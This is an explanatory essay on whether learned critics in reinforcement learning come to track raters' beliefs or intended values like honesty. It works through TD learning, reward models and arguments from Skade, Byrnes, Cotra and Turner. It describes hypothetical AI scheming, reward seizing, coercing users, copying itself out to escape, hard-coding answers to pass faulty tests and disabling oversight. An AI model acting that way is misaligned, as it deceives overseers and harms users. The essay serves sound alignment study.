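# Does a Learned Critic Predict Reward or Track Good Values? The Argument, the Evidence and the Tests

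## What a critic is trained to do, and two senses of "predicting reward"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that it more often takes the kinds of action that brought high reward. AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, and AI companies now use similar methods to turn language models, which begin as predictors of text, into assistants that answer questions and write code. In chess the reward is easy to specify because the rules determine who won. The designers of an assistant want honesty or real helpfulness, which they can't measure directly, so they substitute a person's rating, the output of a network trained on such ratings, or an automatic test.

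Many reinforcement-learning systems contain a critic, also known as a value function, which learns to estimate future reward. When a system plans with its critic, it does whatever the critic scores highly, so the critic's scores are in effect the system's goals. This matters if the raters who assign reward make mistakes, because the critic could learn to score highly either the honesty they meant to encourage or anything that makes them approve. These two critics would behave alike for much of training.

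Simon Skade, an alignment researcher, put the question in this form in *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment*, an introductory series of posts published from December 2025 to January 2026. In the opening post, *Overview and Foundations* (2025), he answers that "reward-prediction beats niceness", where niceness stands for the values the designers intended. Whether he is right depends on what a critic does and how it learns to do it.

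### The parts of the system

In the series' third post, *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), Skade analyses the example of a chatbot with separate components. Suppose a user asks it for the capital of Australia. The actor, which chooses what to do, drafts a reply. The world model predicts what will happen if the chatbot sends that draft, above all what the user will write back. The critic turns this prediction into a single number. If the number is high, the chatbot sends the draft, and if it is low, the actor looks for a better one. A person then rates the reply on whether it seems harmless, helpful and honest, and this rating is the reward signal.

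In Skade's set-up, the actor and the world model first learn from the logs of earlier chatbots. The critic starts untrained and learns only from the ratings, while the actor keeps learning from the critic's scores. The critic's input includes both the predicted reply and the world model's internal activity, which is represented as long vectors of numbers. To predict a user's reaction well, a world model probably has to represent both whether the draft is true and what the user will think of it, so the critic can use both pieces of information.

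### How a critic learns

The quantity that the critic estimates has an exact definition. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the rewards that follow a state s. The value of s under a policy π (a way of choosing actions) is

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E is the average over everything that can happen when the system starts in s and acts by π. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes third adds 0.81. The value depends on the policy as well as the state, so the same half-written answer is worth more if the actor usually finishes its answers well. Each r is the number given as reward during training, and the formula has no term for quality or honesty.

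Nobody can compute that average directly for a chatbot, so the critic has to approach it from experience. The standard method is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of their textbook on the field. After each step from a state s to the next state s′, with reward r on the way, the critic changes its estimate by this rule:

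V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The target, r + γV(s′), is the reward received plus the critic's current estimate of later rewards, discounted by γ. The temporal-difference error is the target minus the old estimate, and the step size α sets how much of that error the critic corrects in each update.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the rule with a driver who repeatedly predicts how much longer his trip home will take. As he leaves the highway, he expects 15 more minutes. A slow truck then holds him up, and ten minutes later he expects another 10. The ten minutes elapsed and the ten still expected make 20, so he already knows that his earlier estimate was too low, with an error of 5 minutes. With α = 0.5, his estimate from the highway exit rises to 17.5 minutes. A Monte Carlo method, which waits for the final outcome before learning, would use the 23 minutes the rest of the drive took and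 raise the estimate to 19.

The same arithmetic works for the chatbot. This example has two states, a half-written answer and the finished answer that follows it. The rater gives the finished answer a reward of 1, and there is no earlier reward. Both values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1.

| | Half-written answer | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Episode 1 | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0 − 0) = 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5 |
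| Episode 2 | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 − 0) = 0.25 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.75 |

After the first episode, the half-written answer still has a value of 0, because the state after it was still valued at 0 when the update was made. In the second episode, that later state starts at 0.5, so the value of the half-written answer rises by half of that, to 0.25. A third episode would raise the half-written answer to 0.5 and the later state to 0.875, and with more repetitions both values approach 1. If the rater approved only seven such answers in ten, both would settle around 0.7.

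The calculation does not use the reason the rater approved the answer. If the answer had been wrong and the rater had not noticed, every number in the table would be the same.

### Reward models, and how people's choices become a number

In the toy chatbot, a person rates each reply. Training a real language model takes far more ratings than people can supply, and people are rather inconsistent when they score answers on an absolute scale. Developers therefore often ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developers then fit a network, the reward model, to these comparisons. It assigns a score R to any answer, and these scores serve as the reward signal.

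The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 2 for A and 1 for B imply that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), summed over all the comparisons. With scores of 2 and 1, a person who picks A adds 0.31 to that sum. A person who picks B adds 1.31, and this pushes the scores together more strongly than a choice of A pushes them apart.

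A reward model that fits its data well can still be wrong about quality. Suppose raters compare a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one and pick the wrong one 70% of the time. The best-fitting scores then put the wrong answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the reward signal includes the raters' bias toward confidence. More comparisons of the same kind from the same raters would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias.

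The reward model scores a finished answer, and that score is the reward. The critic predicts the score from an earlier point, such as when the answer is a third written, so its prediction depends on how the policy, which writes the text, tends to continue. Some writers on alignment use "reward model" and "critic" interchangeably, but errors can arise separately in each part of the system: the reward model can score an answer wrongly, the critic can mispredict that score, and the policy can write text that neither would score highly.

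### Which language models have a critic

Only some current training methods for language models keep a separate critic. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022. The critic is typically a second network much like the language model, and it estimates the final score at each word of the answer. Training then strengthens the choices that led to more reward than the critic predicted and weakens those that led to less. PPO uses the critic only during training. The finished chatbot writes its answers without it, whereas the chatbot in Skade's example uses its critic before every reply.

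Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and the group's average reward replaces the critic's forecast. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first and last answers more likely and the middle two less likely. The rewards may come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, has neither a critic nor a separate reward model. It replaces the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula with the policy's probabilities, relative to those of a fixed reference model, and fits the policy directly to people's choices. The companies behind the leading commercial models publish little about their training, so outsiders often cannot tell which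 of these methods was used for a given assistant.

Skade acknowledges that his example differs from today's language models, which have no separate actor, world model and critic, and which learn to reason by starting from human text. He thinks this starting point probably contributes a good deal to their being mostly nice, but suspects it may matter less as companies do more reinforcement learning. His conclusions therefore apply most directly to a kind of system that few people use as a chatbot today.

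The question also applies to models trained without a critic, although it is harder to state precisely. In GRPO the reward signal shapes the policy directly, and in DPO the raters' choices do. One can still ask which features of a situation determine what the policy does, as one would with a critic, but there is no single component whose scores can be read.

### Two senses of "predicting reward"

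"The critic predicts reward" can mean that, on the training data, the critic's scores come close to the rewards that follow. Temporal-difference learning pushes towards this, so every well-trained critic predicts reward in this first sense, including one that any observer would call honest. In a second, much stronger sense, the critic computes its scores from the things that produce the reward, such as what the rater believes and what the rater will fail to notice, and its scores keep following the reward even when the reward doesn't match the quality of the answer.

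Success in the first sense does not settle whether a critic predicts reward in the second. Suppose a very small critic takes two inputs from the world model. The first, t, is 1 if the draft is true and 0 if it is false. The second, b, is 1 if the rater will believe the draft and 0 otherwise. The critic's score is a weighted sum, w₁t + w₂b. Suppose also that the rater happened to know the right answer in every training conversation, as with the capital of Australia. Then t, b and the reward were always equal. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 predicts those rewards perfectly, so the temporal-difference error is zero and training does not favor one such pair over another.

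Now suppose a rater asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It is not, but the rater is sure it is.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Score in training for a true draft | Score for "No, it isn't" | Score for "Yes, it is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), truth only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1), belief only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5), both equally | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of three critics with identical training records, one scores the true answer higher, another scores the false answer higher, and the third scores them equally. An evaluator could not tell the critics apart from the training conversations alone, however many there were. For any real critic, it is an open question whether it uses the features of a good answer or those of a pleased grader.

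The way neural networks learn could decide it, because some functions are easier to find than others, and training tends to find the easier one when the data allow both. Data in which t and b differ could also decide it. If training includes conversations like the one about the Great Wall, and the rater rewards the falsehood, the belief-only weights predict reward better than the truth-only weights. This is the core of Skade's case for expecting critics to drift towards the rater. Careful designers could also make t and b differ in the opposite direction, by having experts rate answers that sound wrong but are right.

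Such care has a limit. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyses an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. A large reward may mean that something in the world is satisfactory, or that sending the reward was itself the satisfactory thing. No observation can refute the second reading, since every reward ever sent fits it. For the small critic, one can always add a third input, "the reward arrives", that matches the training rewards by definition. The result concerns what evidence can rule out for an ideal reasoner. It leaves open which reading a real network, limited in size and trained in small steps, will learn, and a network may well settle on a simpler reading long before the more exotic one has any effect.

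Predicting that a plan will get high reward is also different from scoring the plan highly. A world model might correctly predict that breaking into the ratings database would produce perfect marks. If the critic's training included nothing like that, the critic may still give the plan a low score, because it bases its estimate on patterns in past cases and can use the world model's conclusions only through those patterns. Finding a detailed representation of the rater inside a network therefore doesn't show what the network's choices depend on.

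### The health coach

A critic can miss the intended values without tracking the grader. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post with a simple mathematical model of when training produces reasoning about reward, distinguished these possibilities using the example of an AI health coach. The coach's reward is a function of the user's heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. That reward comes from a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, which Steven Byrnes criticised in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

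The commenter described three outcomes, deliberately as caricatures:

- The coach seizes the reward signal. It sets its own reward to infinity and fortifies its processors so that nobody can ever set it back.
- The coach maximises the measured quantities against the user's interest. It forces the user to do cardio training forever, on pain of death, and prevents anyone from switching it off.
- The coach does what its designers intended. It suggests sensible exercise routines and cheers the user on.

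Each outcome corresponds to a different critic. The first coach's critic gives high scores to the reward signal itself, the second's to heart rate, sleep and steps, and the third's to something close to the user's health. All three could have done equally well in training, when the coach could not seize or force anything and could improve the numbers only by giving good advice. The second coach is as dangerous to its user as the first, though it need not represent a grader or a reward.

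So whether a system reasons about reward does not determine whether its outcomes are good. The post's author made the same point in reply, noting that the third coach's behaviour is also consistent with a reward-seeker, meaning a system that represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A coach might offer sensible routines because it has worked out that they score well. The author wanted to distinguish systems that merely take highly rewarded actions from systems that think about the grading process and optimise for it. According to the post, this kind of reasoning has already emerged in the training of real models.

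The commenter answered that this conflates two distinctions. One is whether a system plans ahead, and the other is whether it treats the grading process as fixed or as a part of the world it can change. All four combinations are possible.

| | Grading is something it can change | Grading is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Prepares in secret, then takes over its reward signal | Prepares in secret, then forces the user to exercise |
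| Does not plan ahead | Tampers a little by accident, earns reward for it, and tampers more and more reliably | Coerces a little by accident, earns reward for it, and coerces more and more reliably |

The bottom row shows that even a system that isn't scheming could end up seizing its reward. Ordinary trial and error can lead there if the first small steps are within the system's reach and earn reward.

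The chatbot fits the table less neatly than the coach. The coach is graded on facts about the user's body, which a system can pursue without considering who measures them. A chatbot with human raters is graded on approval, which is a fact about the grader's mind. If it tells a rater that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, it leaves the rating process alone, so it belongs in the column where grading is fixed. It is still a reward-seeker if it chose that answer by working out what the rater believes. But it might instead have learned a cruder habit, such as repeating popular beliefs in a confident tone, without representing any rater. The reply would be the same in both cases, and the difference would show only with a rater known to hold unpopular beliefs.

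## Why modelling the rater can fit the data better than valuing honesty

Once training includes mistaken ratings like the one about the Great Wall, the rater's beliefs predict reward better than the truth does. Skade argues that a critic can use those beliefs about as easily as it can use the truth, so he expects the critic to follow the beliefs.

### From honesty to the rater's beliefs

In *What Values May an AI Learn?* Skade suggests that the critic would at first predict reward crudely, perhaps by checking whether the world model predicts that the user will reply with a word like "great" or "amazing". With more training it can combine more information in more complicated ways, but when two functions predict reward about equally well, it will still tend to learn the easier one. How easy a function is for a network to learn may have little to do with how simple it sounds to a person.

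By Skade's definition, the chatbot is honest when its text matches its own world model's beliefs. A critic that valued honesty would have to compare the draft with those beliefs and lower the score where they differ. It might need to learn almost nothing extra to do this. Users complain about falsehoods they recognise, so a world model that predicts their replies has probably learned to detect false drafts, and the critic only needs to use the result. Raters mark down the falsehoods they recognise, so the result also helps to predict reward. On this reasoning alone, the critic could well come to score honest drafts higher.

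A critic that predicts reward from honesty makes errors in two kinds of cases. If the chatbot writes something false and the rater doesn't notice, the critic expects a low reward but the rater gives a high one. If the chatbot writes something true that the rater thinks is false, the reward is lower than the critic expected. Both kinds of error make the critic rely less on honesty.

The world model also represents the user's beliefs, and it has probably learned to compare the draft with them. A critic that lowers the score when a draft conflicts with the rater's beliefs gets both kinds of case right. Skade judges the two comparisons about equally complex, because each checks a draft against a set of beliefs. He concludes that the honesty pattern would lose out to the one based on the rater's beliefs, or might never be learned.

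The small critic from the Great Wall example, whose score is a weighted sum of truth and the rater's belief, shows how training could favour modelling the rater over valuing honesty. Suppose it starts with the truth-only weights, 1 for truth and 0 for belief. After each rating, the critic adds 0.5 × (reward − score) to the weight of every input that was 1.

| Conversation | Score | Reward | Weight on truth | Weight on belief |
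|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 | 0 |
| True answer about the Great Wall, which the rater disbelieves | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| True answer about Canberra, which the rater believes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The Great Wall again | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Canberra again | 0.625 | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |

Each mistaken rating halves the weight on truth. The next ordinary conversation corrects the score, but both inputs were 1, so the correction is split equally between their weights, and the weight on truth regains only half of what it lost. Further conversations like the one about Canberra change nothing, because the score for them is already right. The weight on truth therefore falls by a quarter for every mistaken rating, however many correct ones come in between. After ten mistakes it is about 0.06. With a smaller step size, the weight would still fall, but more slowly.

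Skade tells readers to treat his analysis with caution, and he doubts that a real critic would contain anything like a separate part for honesty. His most doubtful claim is that the two comparisons are about equally hard to learn. A world model that predicts replies needs the user's beliefs directly, whereas the truth is useful mainly because users often know it. That could make the rater's beliefs even easier to read than the truth. On the other hand, beliefs vary from rater to rater, unlike the truth. The rater also may not be the user. If a company hires people to grade finished conversations, the world model has to infer the beliefs of someone who never writes to it. Researchers also have no dependable way yet to separate what a network believes from what it predicts a person would say, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge.

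### How many mistakes it takes

Even if the rater's beliefs are harder to use than the truth, better prediction can make up for the extra complexity. Below is a rough calculation of how soon this happens, using invented numbers that do not come from Skade.

The chatbot makes claims that are either true or false, and a rater approves or disapproves of each one. Raters are wrong about 5% of the claims. In addition, 2% of ratings come out reversed at random, because someone pressed the wrong button or stopped paying attention. An honesty predictor expects approval whenever the claim is true. A rater-belief predictor expects approval whenever the rater believes the claim, so it errs only on the 2% of ratings that come out reversed. The honesty predictor errs when the rater is wrong and the rating is not reversed, and also when the rater is right and the rating is reversed:

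0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.068, or 6.8% of ratings

To weigh these errors against complexity, one needs a common unit. Imagine sending someone the full list of ratings in as few bits as possible. You could send a predictor, followed by corrections for the ratings it gets wrong. A more complex predictor takes more bits to describe but may need fewer corrections. For a predictor that errs on a fraction e of the ratings, the corrections cost, on average per rating,

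H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits

This comes to 0.358 bits per rating for the honesty predictor and 0.141 for the rater-belief predictor, a difference of about 0.217. If the rater-belief predictor takes 1,000 more bits to describe, its better fit makes up for them after about 4,600 ratings (1,000 / 0.217).

| Claims that raters get wrong | Errors of the honesty predictor | Bits saved per rating by modelling the rater | Ratings needed to repay 1,000 bits | Rater mistakes among them |
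|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8% | 0.217 | about 4,600 | about 230 |
| 1% | 2.96% | 0.051 | about 19,600 | about 200 |
| 0.5% | 2.48% | 0.026 | about 38,000 | about 190 |
| 0% | 2% | 0 | no number is enough | none |

Cutting the raters' error rate from 5% to 0.5% multiplies the number of ratings needed by about eight. The number of mistakes needed stays near 200, because correct ratings do little to distinguish the two predictors. The predictors make exactly the same errors only if the raters make no mistakes. The simpler one then wins, which in this illustration is honesty.

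Random carelessness, unlike mistaken belief, delays the point at which the gain from modelling the rater offsets the 1,000 bits, because unpredictable noise hides the raters' real mistakes. If 20% of ratings were reversed instead of 2%, with raters still wrong about 5% of claims, reaching that point would take about 17,800 ratings.

The calculation depends above all on the assumption that training behaves as if it trades off fit against description length. Real networks learn through many small changes to their weights, without calculating description length. A network might keep an early solution long after a better one's improved fit outweighs its extra complexity, or mix the two as the small critic did. The assumption is a fair approximation because networks tend to learn easy functions first, but the thresholds are not forecasts for any real system. They also grow in proportion to the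 extra complexity, which nobody has measured. Modelling the rater would become the better trade-off after about 460 ratings if it required 100 extra bits, and after about 46,000 if it required 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the world model represents both the truth and the rater's beliefs perfectly. If it were wrong about the rater's beliefs on 5% of claims, the rater-belief predictor would also err on 6.8% of ratings and lose its advantage. Modelling the rater helps a critic only if the world model predicts the rater's beliefs more accurately than it would by assuming that the rater is always right. This is easy for widespread misconceptions but may be impossible for slips that vary from person to person.

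A real critic could also learn functions other than these two. For example, it could value truth with a short list of exceptions for popular misconceptions. The list would take fewer bits than a full model of the rater and would remove many of the same errors. Such a critic would score honest answers higher on most topics but would reliably score the falsehood higher on the listed ones.

### Other good qualities

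Honesty is only one case of what Skade calls the "niceness is not optimal" problem. Whatever quality the designers want, raters will sometimes misjudge it, and a critic that also predicts the misjudgements will predict reward better than one that tracks only the quality itself. He doubts that better tools would solve this, because even if designers could monitor an AI's thoughts well enough to judge its honesty without error, a smarter AI might learn enough about its raters' psychology to work out how to make them give reward. Scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge, should reduce the mistakes, but he expects that it won't be enough on its own. On the description-length calculation, fewer mistakes would delay the point at which modelling the rater fits the data better, but wouldn't make honesty the better predictor in the end.

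Skade's second case, "do what the human wants", is meant to weaken the hope that niceness is so much simpler than the alternatives that training finds it first and keeps it. He takes the phrase to mean what the person would like if they knew all the consequences of the AI's actions. Suppose someone asks the chatbot to summarise a lease, and its short, cheerful summary leaves out a clause that will cost the tenant a month's rent next year. The critic can score the summary by whether the tenant will like it using only the tenant's reaction today, which is also what produces the reward. To score it by what the tenant wants, the critic needs the world model to predict the cost and work out what a tenant who knew about it would think. In this case the nicer function is more complex and predicts reward less well.

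"Follow instructions as intended" sounds like a simpler goal. Skade asks how a critic could compute it and how complex the result would be, but leaves readers to work out the answer. One answer, using the lease example, is that the critic would have to infer what the tenant meant by a summary, including things the tenant never thought to mention, and then check the draft against that. For short, clear requests this may be no harder than predicting approval, so his case is weaker for this goal than for "do what the human wants".

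To explain why niceness might seem simple even if it isn't, Skade uses a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, told in 2008. Some biologists before the mid-1960s thought that predators would evolve to limit their own breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. Michael Wade later tested the idea by repeatedly selecting groups of insects for low population. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female ones, rather than to limit their breeding. The biologists had thought of a decent solution and expected evolution to find the same one. Designers may make a similar mistake when they assume that a network will solve a task the way they would. The analogy is weaker for current language models because they are first trained on human text.

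A commenter on Skade's post argued that many different minds might arrive at the same concept of a tree, because trees form a clear group in the world and a good world model will represent them. In the commenter's view, the critic instead learns to model the reward, and it uses the world model's concepts only because those are its inputs. A world model could therefore have an excellent concept of kindness without the critic giving it any weight. The commenter added that a reward is a single number, which leaves little room for the critic to learn rich concepts. Another commenter replied that one number per answer can convey a great deal over a whole training run, especially if the grader is intelligent and applies detailed criteria. That seems right, but if the grader misapplies the criteria in some regular way, the numbers convey those mistakes too.

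Skade also thinks it quite plausible that the critic learns a messy collection of patterns that happen to predict reward but match no human concept. Such a critic could choose well in every training conversation and very strangely in new situations. In the Substack version of *What Values May an AI Learn?*, he adds that a separate critic has an advantage here, because designers could train it mostly on helpfulness. A language model learns its values and skills together, and it may keep tendencies that were useful for solving coding problems.

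### Following the rules unless nobody notices

*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Steven Byrnes, July 2025) makes a parallel argument about obeying rules. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on things visible from outside, such as actions, outputs and the state of the world, and not on the AI's thoughts. Examples are the score in a video game and the output of a reward model that scores a chatbot's text. Such a reward can't distinguish a theft that nobody can detect from no theft, so the AI loses reward for stealing only when someone catches it.

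Byrnes compares two motives that such rewards could strengthen. The rewards support "Follow the rules" inconsistently, because the AI sometimes breaks a rule unnoticed and does better for it. "Follow the rules unless I can get away with breaking them" fits every case. He argues that training will, over time, move the AI from the first motive to the second. His argument has the same structure as Skade's, with rule-following in place of truth and detection in place of the rater's belief.

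His conclusion is much stronger, though. He expects such an AI to scheme, meaning that it would act cooperative while looking for opportunities to do something terrible, such as secretly copying itself to the internet and gathering money and power there. He reasons that a powerful copy outside the laboratory would help the AI score higher on almost anything the reward might measure. He concedes that this step is not airtight, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the most effective strategy. He is also writing mainly about a future kind of AI that learns as he thinks the brain does, with a critic and a world model. He extends the argument to language models only if their abilities come to depend mostly on reinforcement learning.

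Byrnes argues that punishing the AI for breaking rules teaches it which breaches people detect. The AI can learn a rule only by sometimes breaking it, and no supervisor will catch every breach. He applies this even to honeypots, fake opportunities to misbehave that supervisors set up as a test. In a passage he added in December 2025, he imagines a prisoner whom the guards have caught and harshly punished after several escape attempts. One day the guards are dead, the front door is open and a bus is waiting. Nobody would expect the earlier punishments to have cured the prisoner of wanting to leave.

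This reply holds only if unnoticed breaches bring more reward than obedience and the AI can tell in advance which breaches will go unnoticed. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task properly. If it takes a forbidden shortcut, it gets 1.2 when nobody notices and −5 when somebody does. If supervisors check a random tenth of all tasks and always recognise the shortcut, its average reward is 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.58. The critic learns that the shortcut is worse than obedience, and it can't predict when the shortcut will go unnoticed. But if supervisors only check tasks that finish during office hours, the critic can learn that the shortcut is worth 1.2 at night. Random checks therefore help, but only against breaches that a supervisor can recognise. They don't catch a report that omits an awkward fact the supervisor doesn't know, and Byrnes's reply is most convincing for faults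 of this kind.

The prisoner example supports his argument less than it seems to. The prisoner wanted freedom before he ever tried to escape, so it's unsurprising that punishment didn't remove that wish. The dispute is over whether training would give an AI such a wish in the first place.

A commenter raised a similar doubt, arguing that AI assistants that help to supervise need not be perfect as long as the AI in training can't systematically exploit their weaknesses. Byrnes replied that his argument was about what the AI would want to do if it were sure it wouldn't be caught, whether or not it ever got the chance. He compared the AI to a child who enjoys climbing trees and sincerely wants to go to outer space. It is easy to keep the child from taking a rocket, but hard to keep him from wanting to. By the end of July 2025, however, Byrnes had given less prominence to his claim that an AI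 could slide gradually from flattery through manipulation to mind control, and had conceded that this part of his case was not decisive.

The commenter's standard has a close counterpart in the description-length calculation. Modelling the supervisor gives better predictions than assuming that the supervisor is right only if the AI can predict some of the supervisor's remaining mistakes, in which case even rare ones add up. Byrnes and his critic disagree largely about whether the mistakes left after checking by capable AI assistants would be predictable.

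Another objection is that training should prefer "follow the rules" because it is the simpler motive. Byrnes answers with the game Pac-Man, in which touching a ghost is fatal except for short periods when the ghosts turn blue. If the value function of MuZero, a game-playing program made by DeepMind, can learn that exception, he sees no reason why a far more capable AI couldn't learn that rules are fine to break when nobody will find out. In his view, simplicity could decide between the two motives if the AI had no relevant evidence, but the AI will have seen from experience that breaking rules unnoticed is rewarded.

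The example shows that an exception is no obstacle in itself. But the blue ghosts are about as easy to learn as an exception can be, since the color is visible on the screen and a player meets them over and over. An AI has no such signal that a breach will go unnoticed. It has to infer this from what it knows of its supervisors, and it may see few examples. It therefore matters a great deal how much evidence the AI needs, and Byrnes offers no estimate. On the invented figures above, an exception that takes 1,000 bits would need a couple of hundred unnoticed breaches that earned reward. An AI that trains on millions of tasks under loose supervision would probably encounter that many, but one that trains briefly under close supervision might not.

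Developers could also fit a reward model to a large set of labelled examples of good and bad behaviour and hope that it generalises well. Byrnes thinks this may be worse than using human judges directly. An AI that can fool a person can also learn to fool a network that imitates the person's labels. Such networks also give strange scores to inputs unlike their training examples, and reinforcement learning will find and exploit these errors. A penalty on unfamiliar outputs might prevent this, but he expects it would also prevent original ideas. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the reward could fall in proportion to the uncertainty of its estimate. An AI with an unusual plan would then have reason to investigate it safely first, because the penalty would shrink as the uncertainty did.

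A reward model can make a critic more likely to learn either the truth or the rater's beliefs. It averages over many raters, which removes most random reversals but leaves shared misconceptions. Without reversals, the advantage of modelling the rater grows from 0.217 to 0.286 bits per rating, and about 3,500 ratings are enough to offset the 1,000 bits. However, the reward model is itself trained on human labels. If they contain few mistakes, it may learn the truth as the simpler pattern and reward true claims more consistently than the raters did. Its scores would then pass on hardly any of the raters' errors to the critic. Byrnes's reply is therefore strong where misconceptions are common or the AI can exploit faults in the reward model, but weaker where raters rarely make mistakes.

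### Earlier versions of the argument

Both arguments have predecessors from 2022. In *Without specific countermeasures*, Ajeya Cotra imagined a company that trains one powerful model, Alex, with human feedback on many kinds of task. When the raters are wrong and Alex knows better, honesty gets less reward than telling them what they believe. In her example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and Alex discovers that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra called the strategy that gets the most reward "playing the training game", which means looking as good as possible to the people in charge while knowingly disregarding their intent whenever that brings more reward. She argued that even with more careful raters, honesty could at best match this strategy, and only if training contained no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would bring more reward. She called it brittle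 to rely on networks favouring honest strategies anyway when another strategy predictably gets more reward. Her scenario requires more than Skade's, because Alex has to understand that it is in training and plan accordingly, whereas Skade's critic only has to read what the rater believes. She also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the company takes only the most basic precautions.

Yudkowsky had stated the core statistical claim a month earlier in *AGI Ruin* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He wrote that raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best predictive explanation of their answers also predicts the errors. This is a claim about the data, and it doesn't establish that a network will learn the best explanation. Elsewhere in the list, however, Yudkowsky argued that training hard on an exact target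 does not by itself produce a system that pursues the target in new surroundings. Natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet humans who understand this still use contraception. By the same reasoning, a critic that trains on ratings for a long time could end up valuing something other than ratings. This did not reassure Yudkowsky, because it also defeats any plan that relies on the system adopting whatever target its designers train it on.

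## When training produces reward-seeking, and when it does not

Yudkowsky's contraception example was about evolution. The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a similar point about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), but drew a more hopeful conclusion. He argued that a system can earn high reward throughout training without representing reward, and that reward probably won't become its main goal.

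### What Turner's objection refutes

Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. While the AI works, its network is processing the trash, the can and its own movements, so each press strengthens habits such as grabbing trash that appears in the centre of the AI's view. The press doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because no such thoughts contributed to the success. The AI may later work out what the button does, but knowing this gives it no reason to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, because an AI that cares about putting trash away can predict that pressing the button would turn it into one that cares about pressing.

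Turner argues that training can select agents that get a lot of reward without selecting agents that want it. In his example, an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, which is also the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so an agent that wants reward has no advantage over one that wants to reach the goal or red objects.

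That answer holds only if reward matches the goal perfectly. When raters make mistakes like the one about the Great Wall, a habit of saying what the rater believes earns more reward than a habit of telling the truth. Turner refutes the inference from "training used reward" to "the system wants reward", but he doesn't show that training will preserve honesty. A chatbot could lose its honesty without ever thinking about reward.

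He also points out that the theorems guaranteeing a reward-maximising policy assume that the agent tries everything. If those theorems applied to people, anyone's learning algorithm could force them to cross the world for cocaine. People can avoid a cocaine habit by never trying the drug, and an agent with a critic can avoid tampering in the same way. If its critic gives a low score to seizing the button, the agent never tries it, so no reward arrives to correct the score. But a chatbot can't avoid mistaken raters this way, because it meets them in ordinary conversations.

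Turner has narrowed his claim twice. In November 2022 he withdrew his statement that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, because it is not true in general. A training update changes whichever weights would make the rewarded action more likely, which may not be the weights that produced it. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which train a policy to act without planning through a world model.

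The objection is weaker for a critic, because reward is its training target. Turner's point holds only where the training data don't determine what the critic learns to track. In the trash example, a critic could predict every reward from whether the trash is in the can, and it might then give no value to the button.

Turner mentions two complications, both of which apply to today's AI assistants. First, if an agent trains on many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, thinking about reward may help with all of them, while skill at mazes helps only with mazes. Second, starting from a pretrained language model changes which thoughts training can strengthen, and he had not analysed that case.

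### Why different motives can earn the same reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more general way to predict motives in December 2025, which they call the behavioral selection model. A cognitive pattern, in their terms, is a computation inside the AI that influences what it does. A pattern spreads if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. To see which patterns spread, one draws a causal graph of what those actions bring about. A simplified graph for a coding agent might look like this:

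the agent writes code → the tests pass → the agent gets reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern influences the deployed model → the deployed model gains money, power or something else

A pattern can aim at any point in this chain. Suppose one test is faulty and rejects correct code, but the agent can pass it by hard-coding the expected answer.

| What the pattern aims at | What it does about the faulty test | What it might do after deployment |
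|---|---|---|
| Reward | Hard-codes the answer, because passing brings reward | Seizes control of the reward if it can |
| Long-term power (a schemer) | Hard-codes the answer, because reward keeps the pattern in the model | Disables oversight when that looks safe |
| Passing tests, pleasing users and other narrow drives (a "kludge") | Hard-codes the answer, because one of its drives is to pass tests | Repeats its habits, whether or not they still make sense |
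| Code that does what the user needs | Writes correct code and reports the fault | Writes correct code and reports faults |

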